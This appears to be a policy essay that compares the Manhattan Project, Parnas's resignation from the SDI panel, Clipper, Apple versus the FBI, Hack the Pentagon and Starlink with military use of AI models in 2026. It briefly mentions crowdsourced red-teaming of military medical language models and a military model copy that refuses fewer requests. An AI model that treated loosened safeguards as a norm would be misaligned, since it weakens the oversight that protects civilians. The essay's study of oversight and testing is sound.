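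The Manhattan Project scientists had little to bargain with. The government owned the laboratories, the uranium and the bomb, so it would have kept the weapon even if they resigned. They could not appeal to the public either. The public first read the Franck Report in 1946, after censors had cut parts of it. Because of those cuts, Wellerstein (2012) returned to the original in *The Uncensored Franck Report*.

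### Parnas and missile defense

In 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and the Defense Department set up the Strategic Defense Initiative, known as Star Wars. Two years later it invited David Parnas, a computer scientist who had long consulted for the Navy, to join a $1,000-a-day panel on the software that would run the battle. He resigned on 28 June 1985. The Los Angeles Times article *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* described him as the first scientist known to have quit the program.

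Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, published eight essays explaining why. He had no objection to military research in general. His main argument was about software:

1. In most engineering, a small change in conditions causes a small change in results, so engineers can test some conditions and trust the ones in between.
2. Software lacks this continuity. A single untested combination of events can make it fail completely.
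3. Programmers therefore make software reliable by trial and error, testing it under realistic conditions and fixing it in use. The Navy sometimes flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to do this.
4. Nobody could test a missile defense against a real attack. The enemy would choose its own decoys, and the battle would end before anyone could fix a fault.
5. Nobody could therefore trust the system when the country first needed it.

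The Eastport Study Group, the panel Parnas left, reported in *Summer Study 1985* (December 1985) that the necessary software was feasible within several years, though it called battle management the "paramount strategic defense problem". It wanted engineers to design the weapons and the software together, in loosely coordinated parts, so that tests of a small part would indicate how the whole would perform. This approach partly answers Parnas's fourth step, but it does not help much with decoys nobody has seen.

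The panel also set a lower standard than Parnas did. He judged the system against Reagan's promise, while the panel thought an early version would be useful if it made Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed, so both could have been right. The government never built the defense that Reagan described, probably more because of its cost and the end of the Cold War than because of Parnas's essays.

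The panel used only unclassified information in its joint discussions, so Parnas could publish his reasons and other computer scientists could check his argument without access to secret material. He repeated his reasons to a congressional committee in December, as Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*.

### Clipper and the iPhone

In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which encrypted conversations with a strong cipher designed by the NSA but let officials recover the key during a wiretap. Companies did not have to use it, but the law treated strong encryption as a munition, so they needed a State Department license to export any other strong product. AT&T had planned a telephone scrambler without government access, but officials persuaded the company to use Clipper instead and agreed to buy a large number of the devices.

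In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalled testing the government's key escrow system as a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. The NSA gave him a card containing a version of the chip and agreed that he could publish his results. In 1994 he found that a user could keep the strong encryption while blocking the government's access. Some AT&T executives were unhappy, but Bell Labs managers defended his right to publish, and the story ran on the front page of *The New York Times*.

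Officials answered in June 1994 with NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. They pointed out that Blaze thought the method too slow for live telephone calls, and that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would choose something simpler, such as a device without government access. The reply was fair, but it weakened the case for Clipper, since criminals could choose the simpler method too. Blaze thinks the plan would have failed without him, because it required expensive hardware when software was making encryption almost free. The government abandoned the plan by the end of the decade.

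The dispute returned after an attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people in December 2015. The FBI could not unlock an attacker's iPhone, and in February 2016 a court ordered Apple to help. The FBI wanted a new version of the phone's operating system without several security features. Apple said in *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) that it had handed over the data it held but would not write this software, which it compared to a master key for hundreds of millions of locks. It also objected that the FBI was relying on a law from 1789 instead of asking Congress for a new one.

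The judge never ruled. In late March the FBI reported that it had opened the phone with an outside vendor's help. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) found that the vendor had been almost 90 percent finished when prosecutors went to court. The head of the FBI unit leading the search had not checked that his staff had asked the unit that worked with this vendor.

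### Hack the Pentagon

The Defense Department got much better results when it invited outsiders to test its security. In April 2016 it let hackers legally attack some of its systems and paid them for the flaws they found. About 1,400 people registered, and 250 of them sent in at least one report. The first report arrived after 13 minutes, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. The U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* counts 138 valid flaws, all of which the department fixed. The program cost $150,000, or less than $1,100 per flaw, and the department estimated that an ordinary audit would have cost over $1 million.

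The outsiders clearly helped, since they found flaws that earlier tests had missed. But the contest covered only five public websites, and the department excluded its critical networks.

### The cases compared

| | Atomic bomb, 1945 | Missile defense, 1985 | Clipper, 1993–94 | Apple and the FBI, 2016 | Hack the Pentagon, 2016 | Military AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the technology? | Government | Government | Government designs it; companies sell it | Apple | Government | AI companies |
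| Who can check a claim in public? | Nobody | Any software expert | Anyone with a device | Security researchers, in part | Registered hackers | Anyone, for public models; almost nobody, for military use |
| Does the maker run it after sale? | No sale | Never built | No | Partly, through updates | No sale | Sometimes |
| Does the state buy or compel? | Employs the makers | Hires advisers and contractors | Buys, with pressure from export rules | Tries to compel | Buys | Buys, and has threatened to compel |
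| Who suffers if it fails? | Everyone, if control of the weapon fails | The people it should protect | Callers, if keys leak | iPhone owners, if the tool leaks | The department and users of its sites | Civilians, soldiers and people under surveillance |
| Can the maker leave? | Scientists can; the bomb stays | Yes | Yes | Not from a court order | Yes | Yes, at the risk of a security designation |

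### Private ownership and the Starlink precedent

The Defense Department has no frontier AI model of its own, whereas in earlier disputes the government usually had its own alternative to a company's technology. The NSA could design a cipher as good as anyone's, and the weapons laboratories could build a bomb without a company's permission. Private ownership alone is not new. Apple owned the iPhone's software, companies have sold satellite photographs to the military for decades, and the CIA has rented cloud computing from Amazon since the 2010s.

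The closest precedent is Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which Ukraine's army has depended on since 2022. In September of that year, Elon Musk told an engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukrainian troops were trying to retake, according to three people cited in a Reuters investigation (carried by The Asian Age as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory*, 2025). SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

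Ukraine's satellite connections slowed again in October 2026, while Washington and Kyiv were at odds over Ukrainian strikes on Russian refineries. The slowdown affected both Starlink and Starshield, the version SpaceX developed for the US military, and President Zelensky said the limits on Starshield had disrupted his drones. *Musk's meddling in Ukraine's Starlink is a warning to every country* (Alpert, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Musk personally ordered the Starlink cut. Enikos' *Starlink* cites a Reuters report that the order to slow Starshield came from the White House.

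Both reports could be true, since they concern different services, but nobody accepted responsibility. Musk wrote that the government owned Starshield and that the president ultimately decided its limits, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government did not control private companies' decisions. Tucker (2026) reported one ally's reaction in *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine’s Starlink outage, experts say*: "We naturally insist that it works if we're paying for it."

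Government ownership would not necessarily have protected Ukraine. Starshield has only hundreds of satellites and can pass its data by laser through some 11,000 commercial Starlink satellites, according to ČT24's *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád* (2026). Private control has also suited Washington at times. According to Enikos, the Biden administration asked for Starlink to be switched off for Iranian-backed militias in Yemen and Lebanon, and both administrations asked for it to be switched on inside Iran.

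SpaceX can slow a Starlink connection at any moment, whereas Anthropic had no way to reach Claude Gov on classified networks. A service that the vendor operates, as OpenAI says it does with its safety filters, is closer to Starlink. Grok may be too, and the department buys it from the company that controls Ukraine's Starlink connections. The United States can use laws and money against a supplier that misbehaves, whereas Ukraine had to ask for its service back.

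### One model for civilians and soldiers

Satellites and phones also serve both civilians and soldiers, but language models are new in how little work it takes to move them from one job to another. The missile defense system Parnas objected to would have had a single purpose, and its engineers would have known it from the start. A general model can summarize a travel policy or suggest targets depending on what someone types, so neither the engineers who trained it nor the officials who bought it have to decide in advance what it is for.

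In June, Under Secretary Emil Michael described some commercial models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, as "cyber weapons" and expressed concern that companies were releasing them, according to Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026). Few people in 1993 would have called a telephone scrambler a weapon, although the export rules came close to treating it as one.

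Apple's best argument against helping the FBI unlock an iPhone applies poorly to military AI. Apple said that software written to open one phone would endanger every iPhone owner. But a company can make a military copy of its model that refuses fewer requests without changing the public version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. Apple's reasoning would apply if someone stole the military copy, because the thief could use it for anything. The risk of theft is a much better reason to guard that copy closely than to refuse to make it.

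Because the military version of a model is closely related to the public one, outside researchers can help find its flaws. If they find that ChatGPT makes a certain kind of mistake, the Defense Department can check whether its own version does too.

### Behavior its makers cannot predict

Parnas had little faith in the AI of 1985, which consisted mostly of rules copied from human experts. "One never knows when the program will fail," he wrote. Today's models learn from data and handle far more than the obvious cases, which he complained were all that earlier programs could manage. But his warning still applies, and the faults have become harder to repair. A programmer can usually fix a bug in ordinary code by finding the faulty instruction and changing it. To correct a model, engineers retrain it or add instructions, then test whether something else has changed.

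One of his other objections is now dated. The proofs of correctness he had seen covered programs of fewer than 500 lines, but in 2009 researchers in Australia proved an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines correct. His argument that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong, still holds. Nobody knows how to write a complete and exact specification for telling a school from a barracks.

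Frontier models do have something that missile defense lacked. Hundreds of millions of people use them and find their faults every day, which is the trial and error that Parnas thought made software dependable. How much this helps depends on the job:

- Office work in the Defense Department closely resembles office work anywhere, and a person usually has time to correct a mistake.
- In targeting, exercises can imitate some of the conditions of war, but an enemy will try to deceive the software. A model like Claude Gov also cannot receive a quick repair.
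- Nuclear warning has nearly every feature that worried Parnas.

His reasoning is therefore a better guide to which uses deserve trust than to whether the military should use AI at all.

### Uses that outsiders cannot inspect

Staff at AI companies often don't know what the government plans to do with their work, whereas the Manhattan Project's scientists in Chicago knew what the Army was planning, even though their project was more secret than any AI contract. 24 Канал's *АНБ применяет новую ИИ-модель Mythos против Ирана и Китая* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to NSA headquarters to help fit its Mythos model into the agency's systems. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA would say whether the engineers take part in operations.

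Like arms makers, AI companies do not watch the military use their products. But a missile leaves wreckage from which investigators can often identify it, while a model that helped to choose a target leaves evidence only in the military's own records. This is why nobody outside the government can say whether Claude had any part in the Minab school strike. Starlink is also easier to observe than an AI model, because soldiers notice at once when their connection slows.

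Suppliers sometimes learn from leaks how a military uses their products. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that Israel was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The company checked its own business records without reading the customer's files. It probably would not have checked when it did without the newspaper's sources. If an agency ran a model on its own classified network, the supplier would have fewer records to check.

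### Which lessons carry over

Blaze could find the Clipper flaw because he had the device, permission to publish and an employer who stood by him. The government had also made a testable claim that the chip would keep conversations open to lawful wiretaps. Researchers can test public AI models in much the same way, but they cannot test a claim such as "a person approves every strike", because the evidence is in classified logs and in the behavior of officers under pressure.

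Hack the Pentagon offers a partial way around this, since the department let in only people it had approved and decided what they could attack. In the fiscal 2024 defense act, Congress told the CDAO to develop a similar bug bounty for the foundation models that the department adopts, if money was available (U.S. Congress, *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E*). The CDAO did run a crowdsourced test of language models meant to summarize clinical notes and answer questions as a chatbot in military medicine. It turned up more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases" (Defense One, *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services*, 2025). The more than 200 participants included clinicians (CDO Magazine, *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, 2025), who could recognize a summary that might hurt a patient.

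A similar test of targeting software would need intelligence analysts and military lawyers with clearances, and its results would be harder to use than a list of website flaws. The department could fix all 138 holes in its websites, but the 800 findings were only potential problems, and retraining a model to remove one may create another. The Eastport panel's advice would help. If officials give a model a narrow job inside a larger system, they can test it on that job and learn something reliable about how the system will behave.

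The iPhone case is a reason to doubt officials who say they have no alternative. The FBI told Congress and a court that it needed Apple's help while a vendor was finishing a way to unlock the phone. The Defense Department's threat to force Anthropic to supply Claude looks similar, since OpenAI was ready to sign in its place. A court or Congress could require officials to show they have looked for another supplier before compelling a company to build or hand over anything.

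How critics spoke out also mattered. Szilard sent his petition up through the government, and it never reached the president. Parnas and Blaze published, and each got an official response within months. AI company employees with clearances are closer to Szilard's position, since they cannot publish the secrets they learn. They need to be able to raise concerns with someone who has clearance and does not answer to the defense secretary, most obviously the congressional armed services and intelligence committees. A bipartisan Senate bill would go a little way toward this by making the secretary set reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

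The lesson of Starlink is that contracts should tell buyers, before a war starts, who can slow or stop the service, for what reasons and with how much notice. The Defense Department's published terms with AI companies do not specify this, and allies that buy the same models will have even less power to get an answer once fighting begins.
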